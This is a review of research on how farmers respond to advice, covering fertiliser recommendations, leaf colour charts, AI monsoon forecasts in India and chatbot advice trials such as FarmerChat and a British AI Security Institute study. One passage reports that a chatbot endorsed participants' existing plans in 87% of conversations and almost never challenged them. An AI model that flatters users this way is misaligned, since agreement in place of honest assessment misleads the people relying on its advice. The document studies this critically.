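The Mexican grants may have worked by making it less risky to try something new, rather than by relieving a shortage of cash. J-PAL points out that the recommended inputs never cost more than farmers had spent on fertiliser the year before. Farmers with grants also spent about as much on fertiliser as those without. Some farmers could spend the grant only on recommended inputs, while others could buy any farm input, and both groups took up the advice at the same rate. Two years later, the farmers who had been free to choose were using, on average, 0.45 more of the new practices than the restricted group. The researchers suggest that these farmers remembered the advice better and trusted the project more.

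In Bangladesh, farmers' average use of TSP stayed the same even though using less would have saved them money, so a lack of cash cannot explain the result.

Farmers may also see no reason to trust a recommended dose, because they cannot tell whether it came from a careful test of their soil or from a table for the whole district. Cole and Sharma (2017) describe an earlier trial in the Indian state of Bihar, in which researchers tested the soil of more than 800 farmers, gave them cards with the results and explained the cards in person. Several months later, the farmers' fertiliser use had not changed. Oyinbo and colleagues attribute this mainly to farmers' lack of confidence in the recommendations. But believing that soil testing is useful may not be enough to change what farmers do. In Bangladesh, about three-quarters of farmers thought that it helped the soil or the harvest, but the soil-test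 cards did not change how much fertiliser they used.

A third explanation is that farmers respond to the general message and ignore the exact figure. This fits the East African texts well, since "use lime" worked about as well as "use this much lime". The reaction to TSP also fits. TSP comes in 50 kg bags, and most of the farmers who stopped using it seem to have been using a bag or less. A farmer who learns that she needs a small fraction of a bag may reasonably decide not to buy one.

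The cards were also hard to use. Each soil-test card listed 20 doses, covering five fertilisers for four types of rice, all in grams per decimal (a hundredth of an acre). Cards with the official doses listed twice as many because they covered two depths of plot. Farmers with less schooling were more likely to give up TSP, which suggests some of them misunderstood the advice. Beg and colleagues could not test whether the difficulty of the cards, the size of the bags or lack of interest mattered most.

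Farmers in Nigeria seem to have cared about price information that helped them judge whether fertiliser would pay, even in a bad year, which suggests that farmers don't ignore all numbers. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) have registered a larger trial of this idea, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. In 240 Nigerian villages, they are comparing AI advice that explains how uncertain the returns are with AI advice that gives only agronomic and price information.

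### A rule that farmers can check

A leaf colour chart is a plastic strip with four panels, from yellowish green to dark green. The farmer holds it against a rice leaf, and if the leaf is too pale, the plant needs nitrogen. Islam and Beg tested the chart in a related trial in Bangladesh. According to J-PAL, farmers got a chart and a training session on when to check the leaves, when to apply fertiliser and how much to use each time. Each chart cost about $1 and lasts several seasons. Farmers with charts cut their use of urea, and their yields did not fall.

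The farmers who later got the fertiliser cards came from the same study population, so the cards did not fail because these farmers could not or would not change how they used fertiliser. The comparison is imperfect because the chart covers one nutrient and the cards covered five. But the chart has the clear advantage of giving a reading from the crop as it grows, which the farmer can repeat whenever she likes, while a soil-test dose is a forecast made before planting. This advantage matters because, as PxD's *Assessing the Impact of Leaf Color Charts on Cotton Farmers* notes, the returns to fertiliser vary so much that farmers struggle to see whether it worked. The farmer also takes the readings in her own field, so she fits the advice to it herself.

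It is less clear whether farmers keep using the rule. Researchers in China planned to revisit 1,200 rice-farming households in 200 villages from late August 2026, almost six years after handing out charts. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Causal Misperception and Persistent Fertilizer Overuse in China* (2026), they want to know whether farmers still believe that greener rice is always better, although yields start to fall once the leaves are too green. In the main comparison, the villages with charts had already received soil-test results and the control villages had received neither, so any lasting difference could come from the soil tests. A registry revision eight days later also removed long-run use of the chart from the list of outcomes.

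Charts work because nitrogen visibly changes a leaf. Phosphorus and potassium cause no visible change while the crop is growing. *Learning to Appropriately Use Technologies* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2020) links this to its finding that Chinese farmers use too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium. A chart could not have helped the farmers in Bangladesh with TSP. But they could have tried the lower dose on one strip of a field and compared the harvests, much as IPA and PxD advised Kenyan farmers to try lime on a small part of their land first.

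## How do farmers respond to a forecast that leaves the choice to them?

A leaf colour chart lets a farmer take her own readings but comes with a rule for acting on them, while a weather forecast has no such rule.

For Indian farmers without irrigation, the most important date of the year is the local onset of the monsoon, when continuous rain begins. A few wet days in May or June can be a false start, and seedlings may die in the dry spell that follows. The onset affects when to sow, what to sow and how much. An early monsoon usually means a long season, which suits cotton and other cash crops. When the rains are late, a farmer may do better to plant less land, spend less on fertiliser and labour, or look for work elsewhere. Across India, a monsoon that arrives three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%.

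Farmers have to make many of these decisions before the rain comes. The India Meteorological Department forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, but that date is almost useless for predicting when the rain will reach other regions.

### Good news and bad news in Telangana

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 trial of a local monsoon forecast with about 1,240 households in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. Researchers randomly chose 100 villages where farmers could get the forecast and 50 where they could get insurance against a late monsoon. The other 100 were the control group. Interviewers first gave each farmer ten beans and asked her to spread them over the two-week periods in which the monsoon might arrive. The average position of the beans measured her prior belief, meaning when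 she expected the monsoon before hearing any forecast.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. It predicted that the rains would start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29 June and continuous rain after that. Interviewers told farmers that the forecast had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. About 88% of the farmers offered the forecast took it, and it proved correct.

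A farmer who trusts both her own judgment and the forecast to some extent should end up somewhere between the two:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × prior belief + *w* × forecast

If the errors in a farmer's own expectation and in the forecast both follow a bell curve, the best weight to give the forecast is *w* = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²𝒻), where σₚ is the typical error of her expectation and σ𝒻 is that of the forecast. Onset dates in Telangana vary with a standard deviation of about 20 days, so a farmer who knew only the average date would have a typical error of about 20 days. A forecast that is within a week about three-quarters of the time has a typical error of about 6 days. If she fully believed that record, she would give the forecast a weight of 400 / (400 + 36), or about 0.9.

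Farmers moved much less than that. About two weeks after the first visit, beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the actual onset than in the control villages, which cut the average gap from about ten days to just over seven. Farmers may have been less cautious than this suggests, because placing beans is an imprecise way to state a belief and one farmer in eight never took the forecast. But some caution was also reasonable, since farmers had only the interviewers' word for the forecast's record. Their trust in it rose after the monsoon arrived on time.

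As J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* explains, everyone got the same predicted date, but it was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one. Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into thirds by their prior beliefs and compared each third with control farmers who had expected the same thing:

| What the forecast meant for the farmer | Land cultivated | Total spending on the farm |
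|---|---|---|
| Bad news: later than she expected | −22% | −9% |
| No news: about when she expected | −3% | −4% |
| Good news: earlier than she expected | +21% | +31% |
| All farmers together | −6% | +2% |

Only the fall in land after bad news and the rise in spending after good news can be clearly distinguished from chance. The 21% rise in land is borderline, and an earlier summary by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, put it at 15%. But the difference between the good-news and bad-news groups is strong for both land and spending. Farmers who got good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. The researchers had planned to use two groups, but added the middle one after finding that about 40% of farmers already expected the forecast date. This change is less of a concern because an analysis without any groups gave the same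 pattern.

Among farmers who expected an early monsoon, those offered insurance cultivated about 30% more land, while those offered the forecast cut back. Insurance made it safer for these farmers to act on their mistaken belief, which the forecast corrected.

The trial is much better evidence that farmers used the forecast than that it left them better off. Those who got bad news earned about $400 less from farming than similar control farmers, a larger fall than their cuts in planting would explain. Those who got good news spent about $440 more but made no more profit, perhaps because heavy floods hit many villages in July. Burlig and colleagues report that food consumption per person rose by 7% across all farmers offered the forecast, and they argue that the bad-news farmers made up elsewhere for their lower farm profits. But once they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested,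 the rise could easily be due to chance.

### When everyone responds and the average is zero

Suppose 100 farmers each plan to plant 2 hectares. After receiving a forecast, the 50 who had been too pessimistic expand to 2.2 hectares, and the 50 who had been too optimistic cut back to 1.8. The average is still 2 hectares, the same as in a control group that received no forecast. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore zero, even though the forecast changed every farmer's plans.

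Something close to this happened in Telangana. Across all farmers, the average changes were a 6% fall in land and a 2% rise in spending, neither distinguishable from zero. Without the beans, the researchers might have concluded that farmers had ignored the forecast. Texts about lime carry less of this risk, because most of the farmers they persuade will buy more lime.

Splitting farmers by prior belief still misses some who used the forecast. A farmer who already expected the monsoon in mid-June may have been relieved when the forecast confirmed this, then planted exactly what she had planned. Her planting records could not distinguish her from a farmer who ignored it.

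### Why there is no single way to comply

Even two farmers with the same prior belief can have good reasons to respond differently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start. A farmer who sows now earns an extra $40 from the longer season if the rain continues, but loses $160 in seed and labour if a dry spell follows. Sowing now makes money on average only if (1 − *p*) × 40 is more than *p* × 160, where *p* is the chance of a false start. This is true only when *p* is below 20%, so she should wait. Her neighbour would gain the same $40, but he has a well and would lose only $40 in a dry spell. His threshold is 50%, so he should sow.

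In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like this that a forecaster cannot work out the best action for each farmer, because the forecaster does not know who has a well, who has a relative with a steady job, or who would go hungry if the crop failed. "Wait to sow" would be bad advice for the neighbour. A message that the rains are not expected for two weeks is little better, because it leaves out the probability, which both farmers need. With an accurate probability that they understand, they can each make their own decision.

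A forecast like this recommends no action, so farmers cannot agree or disagree with it, but it can still influence them. Aitken and colleagues propose judging a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, not by whether researchers think the decisions were correct. They also warn against relying on one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed after a forecast of dry weather may get a lower yield in a good year and still have made a sensible choice. Their test works only if farmers have understood the forecast, since a farmer who misreads it may also change her plans.

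Some forecasts come close to instructions. If heavy rain is forecast for tomorrow, nearly every farmer has reason not to spray pesticide today. In a trial in Pakistan, farmers who got such forecasts were less likely to spray or irrigate before heavy rain, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a review hosted by the University of Chicago. The review counts six rigorous randomised trials of forecasts, and farmers changed their behaviour in five of them.

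### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would start locally. The forecasts gave probabilities and combined two AI weather models with more than a century of rainfall records.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, describe how the team chose the models. The team ran AI models on past seasons, some as far back as 1965, and compared the predicted monsoon onsets with rain-gauge records. In the main monsoon region, the error in most models' 15-day forecasts was about two days smaller than the error from using the historical average date. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, partly for practical reasons. The University of Chicago Institute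 for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation, announced that these two consistently outperformed the rest, but Masiwal and colleagues report that no model was best on every measure and in every region.

To be useful, a forecast must improve on more than the historical average, because farmers also know whether the monsoon has started. Aitken and colleagues give the example of an area around 18° north, where the monsoon begins in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. If it hasn't begun by 26 June, a farmer can rule out every year in which it came earlier. That leaves about 21% of years, so the chance that it begins in the coming week is 9/21, or roughly 42%. The researchers call this the "evolving-expectations" model and update it each week for every area where the monsoon has not yet begun.

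More than a week ahead, neither AI model was reliably better than this simple calculation. NeuralGCM was also overconfident: events it gave a high probability happened less often than it predicted. Farmers who trusted its raw forecasts might have been worse off than if they had relied on the calendar and watched the sky.

The team therefore fitted a statistical model that combines the probabilities from the evolving expectations with the rainfall predicted by both AI models to estimate the chance of onset in each of the next four weeks or later. It can give the AI models more weight for next week than for a month ahead. It also gives a predicted wet spell more weight at a time of year when such spells usually mark the real onset. The team scored the combined forecast by the squared gap between each probability and what happened. One week ahead, it scored about 15% better than the evolving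 expectations alone, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

The 2025 season was a hard test for the forecasts. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer in central India who had heard the news from the south could easily have prepared for early rain. On 20 May, the two AI models had predicted both the early arrival and the long dry period. Over the season, the blend scored about 20% better than historical averages, which is impressive but covers only one season.

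The texts did not always arrive in time. The team sent farmers forecasts of when the rains would start in 28 large squares of land, each more than 200 km from north to south. In seven of these, the rains that matter for planting had begun before the first message went out, so farmers there could not have used the forecast to decide when to sow, however much they trusted it.

### How many farmers changed their plans?

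Published figures differ on the share of farmers who acted on the 2025 forecasts. In a written reply to parliament, reported in IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a minister said that 31–52% of farmers adjusted their planting decisions, mostly about when to prepare the land and sow. Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting* quotes the newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, which puts the share at around a quarter of the 38 million farmers.

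The minister's figure comes from phone surveys by the government's farmer call centres in two states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. These are almost certainly the surveys described in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, for which the organisers selected 7,275 farmers in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. The range may reflect differences between the states or between rounds of calls. The newsletter attributes its figure of a quarter only to "a self-reported survey". That figure could come from another PxD survey, in Odisha, which selected 15,000 users of a voice service and deliberately included more of those who listened most. It could also come from a calculation that includes farmers who did not remember the message. If half of all farmers remembered it and half of those changed their plans, the share would be 50% among those who remembered and 25% among all farmers.

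Whichever survey it came from, the quarter is an estimate from a sample, applied to all 38 million farmers who were due to get a text. Both figures are also self-reported. A bigger problem is that neither has a comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year. In Telangana, 57% of control farmers, who had no forecast, grew a different mix of crops from the year before. Some of the farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar who said they had adjusted their plans would surely have done so anyway.

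Farmers' opinions of the forecasts are an even weaker guide to what they did. In a 2024 pilot with 9.45 million farmers, 90% found the forecasts useful for planting decisions, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. This may be consistent with the lower shares who changed their plans in 2025, since a forecast can be useful by confirming a plan.

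The Telangana results cannot show how farmers responded to the 2025 forecasts, because farmers in Telangana heard the forecast from a visitor who explained its record and left an information sheet. A text message might well have had less effect. On the other hand, the 2025 forecasts came every week, so farmers could watch them become more certain as the rains approached.

Odisha did have a randomised comparison. In 57 of the state's blocks (subdivisions of a district), farmers got the forecast by both recorded call and text, and in 61 blocks they got only texts. PxD's researchers then surveyed 1,007 farmers in the first set and 1,051 in the second. The difference in outcomes between the groups shows the effect of adding calls, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because every farmer in the comparison was due to receive it. If the outcomes were the same, that could mean the texts gave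 farmers all the information they needed, or that farmers ignored both texts and calls.

The survey could also miss a small effect. With about 1,000 farmers in each group, and half of them changing their plans anyway, it would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 percentage points. The threshold is actually higher because farmers in the same block share the same weather and tend to make similar decisions. PxD lists the experiment as completed, but its registry entry gives no results.

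## How often do people act on chatbot advice, and can their answers be trusted?

When researchers ask people whether they followed a chatbot's advice, between half and three-quarters say yes. The East African text messages changed the behavior of about 2 in 100 farmers. Chatbots may well be more persuasive than texts, but much of this gap probably comes from how researchers measured the two. The figure for texts measures the effect of the advice and is based largely on purchase records, whereas the chatbot figures are based on what users said they did.

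### What FarmerChat users said

Farmers can ask FarmerChat about crops, livestock and the weather by typing, speaking or sending a photo. *Farmer.Chat* (2024), an early description of the service, drew its evidence on trust from focus groups, interviews, usability tests and surveys with just over 300 users. In July and August 2025, 60 Decibels, a company that surveys people for businesses and charities, phoned 450 users in Kenya for a larger survey. Its public summary, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, reports that 99% called the advice trustworthy and 66% said they had acted on it. Of those who said they had acted, 80% described something that at least partly matched FarmerChat's recommendation.

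The most careful part of the survey was matching what farmers said they did with what FarmerChat had advised. Digital Green gave 60 Decibels each user's last three questions and FarmerChat's answers. The interviewer, who could see the questions but not the answers, reminded the farmer of a question, asked whether he remembered it, and then asked what he had done as a result. Analysts later compared his account with the logged answer. It was a complete match if FarmerChat had recommended feeding a young goat two kinds of grass and the farmer had done so. A farmer who bought a supplement for his chickens but ignored the advice to give them herbs and greens was a partial match. FarmerChat advised another farmer to rear black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticides instead, which counted as no match.

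Multiplying 66% by 80% suggests that 53% of users followed the advice at least partly. That is slightly too high, because the 66% leaves out 18 farmers who remembered none of their questions. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the full report, puts the share of all 450 at 49%. Its figures imply roughly these numbers:

| | Farmers | Share of all 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered at least one of their last three questions | 432 | 96% |
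| Said they acted on the answer | 285 | 63% |
| Described an action that matched at least partly | 220 | 49% |
| Described an action that matched completely | 110 | 24% |

So about half of the users, or a quarter on the stricter measure, said they had done what FarmerChat recommended. Even these figures are too high, because 60 Decibels classed 23% of the actions as cases where the farmer had only learned something, such as a market price.

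The matching does show that people's general answers are unreliable. A fifth of the farmers who said they had acted on FarmerChat's answer described doing something it had not recommended. Some may have been thinking of a different conversation, or of advice from someone else.

But a match does not prove that the farmer did anything, because he had read the answer and could repeat it to the interviewer without having followed it. It also does not prove that FarmerChat changed his mind. In one of the report's examples, a farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening. FarmerChat told him that either was fine but to avoid the hottest part of the day, and he sprayed in the morning. Anyone who avoided spraying in the midday heat would have matched that advice.

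### Who answered the phone

The farmers in the survey were not typical of Kenyan smallholders. Just over half had been to a university, polytechnic or similar, and only 28% were women. All had used FarmerChat at least once since January 2025. 60 Decibels drew its sample at random from a list of 7,131 users that Digital Green supplied. It wrote the report for Digital Green and did not say who paid for it.

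A bigger problem is that only 19% of the people approached took part. Farmers who like a service are probably more willing to spend 40 minutes on the phone talking about it, which pushes the headline figure of 49% up by an unknown amount. If none of the people who didn't respond had followed the advice, the true share would be 0.19 × 49%, or about 9%. If all of them had, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but the report's margin of error of about 4 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the bias from who agreed to take part.

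Some of the other answers suggest that farmers tended to be positive about everything. Among those who had applied none of the advice, 79% still said FarmerChat had made them much more confident in their farming decisions, compared with 85% of those who had applied all of it. The 79% may have been sincere, since reading about a problem can make people more confident before they act. They may also have wanted to be polite to an interviewer who was calling about the app.

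60 Decibels also classed 61% of the farmers as "meaningful users", against a benchmark of 27% for digital farming services in Kenya. The term covers farmers who would strongly recommend the service, say it meets most of their needs and say it gave them a much better season. Farmers could qualify without naming anything they had done differently, so the figure does not measure behaviour.

### A British trial with a control group

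The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a larger study that avoided some of these problems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. In July 2025, they randomly assigned most participants to spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. The rest, about one in nine, talked to the same model about their hobbies. Around 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, so even if satisfied users were more likely to return, that could not have distorted the results much.

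By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

The chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, in roughly two out of five of its messages, which makes the second figure less odd. But the second figure makes the first hard to interpret. People may really follow most suggestions about hobbies, which are often easy and fun to try, or many people may say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed any kind of advice. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

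The control group also got advice, on a different subject, so the gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure the influence of the advice either. Luettgau and colleagues describe the 75% as evidence of substantial influence on behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. They acknowledge that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought looked best.

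The researchers also varied how the chatbot gave advice. Telling it to be more specific, or to follow good practice on safety, made no clear difference to how many people said they followed its advice. Giving it personal information, such as the participant's age and questionnaire answers, raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percentage points.

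People may take less advice from a personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one, at least at first. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot reported taking less of its advice than people with an ordinary one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap then narrowed, mainly for people whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand.

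Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know things about a stranger can feel intrusive. But one of the two personalised versions drew on earlier conversations, and there were none on the first day. The researchers note that its instructions, which were different from the start, might explain the early gap. Together, the two studies suggest that personalisation has a modest effect that depends on how developers do it.

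### Serious advice and well-being

People in the British trial seemed just as willing to follow serious advice as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to pick out the most important advice in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take. The share of people who said they followed the advice did not vary clearly with these ratings, and it stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. The share was lowest, at 62%, among people with the most severe problems.

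There is only weak evidence for Luettgau and colleagues' worry that people are not more careful when more is at risk. The researchers did not assign people to receive serious or trivial advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The model also rated only one piece of advice per conversation, and a participant who reported following the advice may have been thinking of another piece. For example, a man whom the chatbot encouraged to change careers and update his CV could have updated only his CV and still said he had followed the advice.

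Immediately after the conversation, people who got advice on a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no difference. The researchers' software blocked the few replies it judged harmful, so the results do not show how people would fare with an unfiltered chatbot.

In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who said they had not. They also rated the advice about one point more helpful on a five-point scale, and this gap was the same whether the advice was about a personal problem or a hobby. Following almost any advice might do people good. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

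### Checking answers against shop records

Researchers can rarely check what people say about advice against what they did. Four of the text-message trials in East Africa are exceptions, because the researchers had both survey answers and purchase records for lime.

Fabregas and colleagues calculated the effect of the texts on lime once from surveys and once from purchase records, then divided the survey result by the purchase result. The ratio was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.38. (The effect on lime purchases across all six trials is also 1.19, but that is a separate calculation.) Suppose 30% of control farmers use lime and purchase records show that the texts raised the odds of using it by a factor of 1.2. The share among farmers who got the texts would then be 34%. If surveys inflate that factor by 1.19, it becomes 1.43 and the share appears to be 38%, which doubles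 the apparent effect from 4 points to 8.

One explanation is social desirability, which means giving the answer one thinks will make a good impression. The texts had told farmers to use lime, and then someone phoned to ask whether they had. In the 2017 trial by IPA and PxD, farmers who said they had used lime but had not redeemed a lime coupon were 5 percentage points more likely than others to be unable to say which shop they had bought it from. Among those who named a shop, 17% named one that had not stocked lime at the time, compared with 9% of farmers whose answers and coupons agreed.

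The 9% is a reason not to call all the others liars. Farmers whose coupons matched their answers also named the wrong shop fairly often, so either people forget where they bought things or the stock records were wrong. Among the farmers whose answers didn't match their coupons but who named a shop, 83% named one that had stocked lime.

The coupons may instead have missed real purchases. About 36% of farmers in that trial also took part in One Acre Fund's programmes, which sell lime directly to farmers. These farmers were 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to follow the lime advice according to the survey, but no more likely according to the coupons. Some of them had probably bought lime from One Acre Fund and reported it truthfully in the survey. Fabregas and colleagues conclude that the real effect lies between the two estimates, and they use the lower one.

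### Why a habit of saying yes can cancel out

Survey answers can be far from the records without exaggerating the effect of advice, as happened with fertiliser. In KALRO's trial, 81% of control farmers said they had used fertiliser, but coupon records showed only 41% buying it. In the two trials by IPA and PxD, the figures were about 15% in the surveys and 2% in the coupon records. Most of these gaps probably come from fertiliser that farmers bought elsewhere. The effect of the texts on fertiliser was no larger in the surveys than in the coupon records, and may have been smaller.

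A simple equation explains how this can happen:

reported share = *p* + *s* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of people who followed the advice, and *s* is the share of the rest who falsely say they did. Suppose the texts raise the true share of farmers using lime from 30% to 34%, and in each group, one in ten of the farmers who did not use it say they did. The survey would then show 37% for the control group and 40.6% for the farmers who got texts. Both figures are too high, but the difference between them is 3.6 points, slightly less than the true 4.

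Now suppose that only farmers who got the texts make false claims, because only they know which answer the researchers want. The survey then gives 30% for the control group and 40.6% for the farmers who got the texts, so a 4-point effect looks like 10.6 points. A control group therefore protects against a general habit of saying yes, but not against one that the advice creates. The FarmerChat survey has no control group, so even the general habit would inflate its headline figure.

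Errors of memory are harder to predict. The figure falls if a farmer forgets a small change she made months ago, and rises if she thinks she applied lime this year when she did so last year. People also forget where an idea came from. A farmer who credits FarmerChat with a neighbour's advice overstates the chatbot's influence, even if he reports his own actions accurately. Reminding farmers of their own questions, as 60 Decibels did, probably reduces forgetting, but it could also encourage them to credit the chatbot with advice they got elsewhere.

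### Choices that researchers could observe

Two recent experiments recorded what people chose after getting advice from an AI. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension pot among eleven investment products. The researchers then showed each person one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and let them change their choices. OpenAI models had produced both recommendations in 2024, one aggressive and the other more conservative. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed.

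After seeing the AI's advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. About 77% of all participants therefore moved at least some way in that direction. If Choi and colleagues had asked people whether they had followed the advice, most of that 77% could truthfully have said yes, and the result would have looked much like the British one.

But people who changed their portfolio went only about halfway to the recommendation on average, and some of them might have changed it on a second look anyway. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Their final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did, where 100% would mean everyone copied the AI and 0% would mean everyone ignored it. This is still a large influence, but about half of what you would infer from the 77%. Adding a short explanation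 of the recommendation made no clear difference.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people act on advice they find convincing. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure.

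Their donations hardly reflected this. People who talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. These differences could all be due to chance. With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the results are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by as much as £10. But they give no sign that the more convincing adviser had more influence.

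People may have liked the chatbot's advice partly because it agreed with them. In the conversations, it endorsed what the person was already planning to do in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it almost never challenged anyone. Someone who plans to give £20, hears that this is a generous and sensible amount and then gives £20 can truthfully say that she followed the advice, although it changed nothing. Likewise, 99% of FarmerChat users called its advice trustworthy, but this may be poor evidence of how much it changed what they did.

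### Trials of FarmerChat in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two randomised trials of FarmerChat are under way, and neither registry entry lists any results yet. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which covers 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, and runs until March 2027. In a quarter of the villages, the team helps farmers install the app and shows them how to ask it questions. In another quarter, farmers watch a video about a local farmer, which is meant to raise their ambitions. A third quarter gets both, and the last gets neither and serves as a control group, which the 60 Decibels survey lacked.

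One of the trial's main outcomes is farmers' "agency / decision-making capabilities", alongside their knowledge, their use of advice and the practices they adopt. This is unusual, because studies of farming advice usually treat adoption, yields or income as the main outcomes. Depending on how the researchers measure agency, the trial could show whether farmers who use the chatbot become better at making decisions or just do more of what it recommends. The registry entry does not include details of the measure.

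The Ethiopian trial has the slightly different aim of testing whether a chatbot does more good when used by extension agents or by farmers. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), Abate and colleagues plan to follow about 2,600 households in 317 villages in the Oromia region until January 2028. In a third of the villages, agents learn to use FarmerChat themselves. In another third, they also encourage farmers to use it. The remaining villages are the control group.

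The FarmerChat trial may be too small to detect effects like those of the text messages. Abate and colleagues expect it to detect an increase of 0.17 standard deviations in the use of chemical fertiliser, which 45% of farmers already use. They convert this to 3.5 percentage points, but for a yes-or-no measure of use, 0.17 standard deviations would be about 8.5 points (0.17 × √(0.45 × 0.55)). Both figures are larger than the texts' average effect of 2 points, so finding "no clear effect" would not mean that FarmerChat had done worse than the texts.

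The Ethiopian team will measure results with household surveys and data from the app. The app can record what a farmer asked but not what she did in her field, so the adoption figures will again depend largely on what farmers say. Farmers whom an agent has encouraged to use FarmerChat may feel some pressure to report that it helped. Confidence in decision-making is also a main outcome of the trial, but a farmer can become more confident without making better decisions. The researchers will also test what farmers know, so they can at least check whether confidence and knowledge rise together.

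## Why do farmers reject advice, and when are they right to?

In most trials, farmers who don't follow a recommendation are all counted the same way, whatever their reasons. One may have worked out that it would lose her money, while another may have wanted to follow it but found that the shop had run out of what she needed. The reason matters because a more persuasive message would help only some of these farmers and would harm others.

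### Wrong for the plot, or out of reach

Many Kenyan maize farmers don't use hybrid seed, even though hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields and profits by 40–100% at research stations. Ignorance can't be the main reason, because about 90% of households in a large survey had planted hybrid maize at some point.

Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used that survey to test whether hybrid seed was profitable for every farmer. The survey followed the same households from 1996 to 2004, and at least 30% of them switched to or from hybrid seed between one round and the next, so she could compare their harvests with and without it. She combined these comparisons with a model of how farmers choose seed to estimate the return even for farmers who didn't use it. The average return was about 60% before the cost of getting the seed, but some farmers could expect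 150% and many others nothing.

Farmers with fairly high returns planted hybrid seed in every round of the survey. Those who gained almost nothing after costs planted it in some rounds and not in others. But a small group who stood to gain the most, about 150%, did not plant it. These farmers lived far from anywhere that sold seed and fertiliser, and Suri argues that the cost of getting supplies used up most of the gain.

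If she is right, most farmers who rejected hybrid seed had good reason to. "Plant hybrid maize" is bad advice for farmers who can expect no gain from it. The remote farmers would gain, but the advice costs them too much to follow, and a nearer shop would help them more than a text message. The 150% figure is less certain than the rest because it describes harvests these farmers never grew, so it depends heavily on the model. More standard methods applied to the same data give average returns from about zero to 200%.

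### The biggest harvest or the biggest profit

Advice that increases a farmer's harvest can still lose her money. Suppose a bag of fertiliser costs $30 and maize sells for 20 cents a kilo. The first bag adds 300 kg to the harvest, worth $60, so she makes $30. The second adds only 100 kg, worth $20, so she loses $10 on it. An agronomist who wants the biggest harvest will recommend two bags, but the farmer should buy only one.

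Duflo, Kremer and Robinson found a case where farmers would have been right to reject official advice. They tested several amounts of fertiliser on farmers' own maize plots in western Kenya. The Ministry of Agriculture's recommendation was unprofitable for the average farmer in the sample, according to J-PAL's *Rates of Return to Fertilizer*. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Technology Adoption* puts the average return on a smaller dose at 36% over a season, enough to raise a typical farmer's net income by about 15%.

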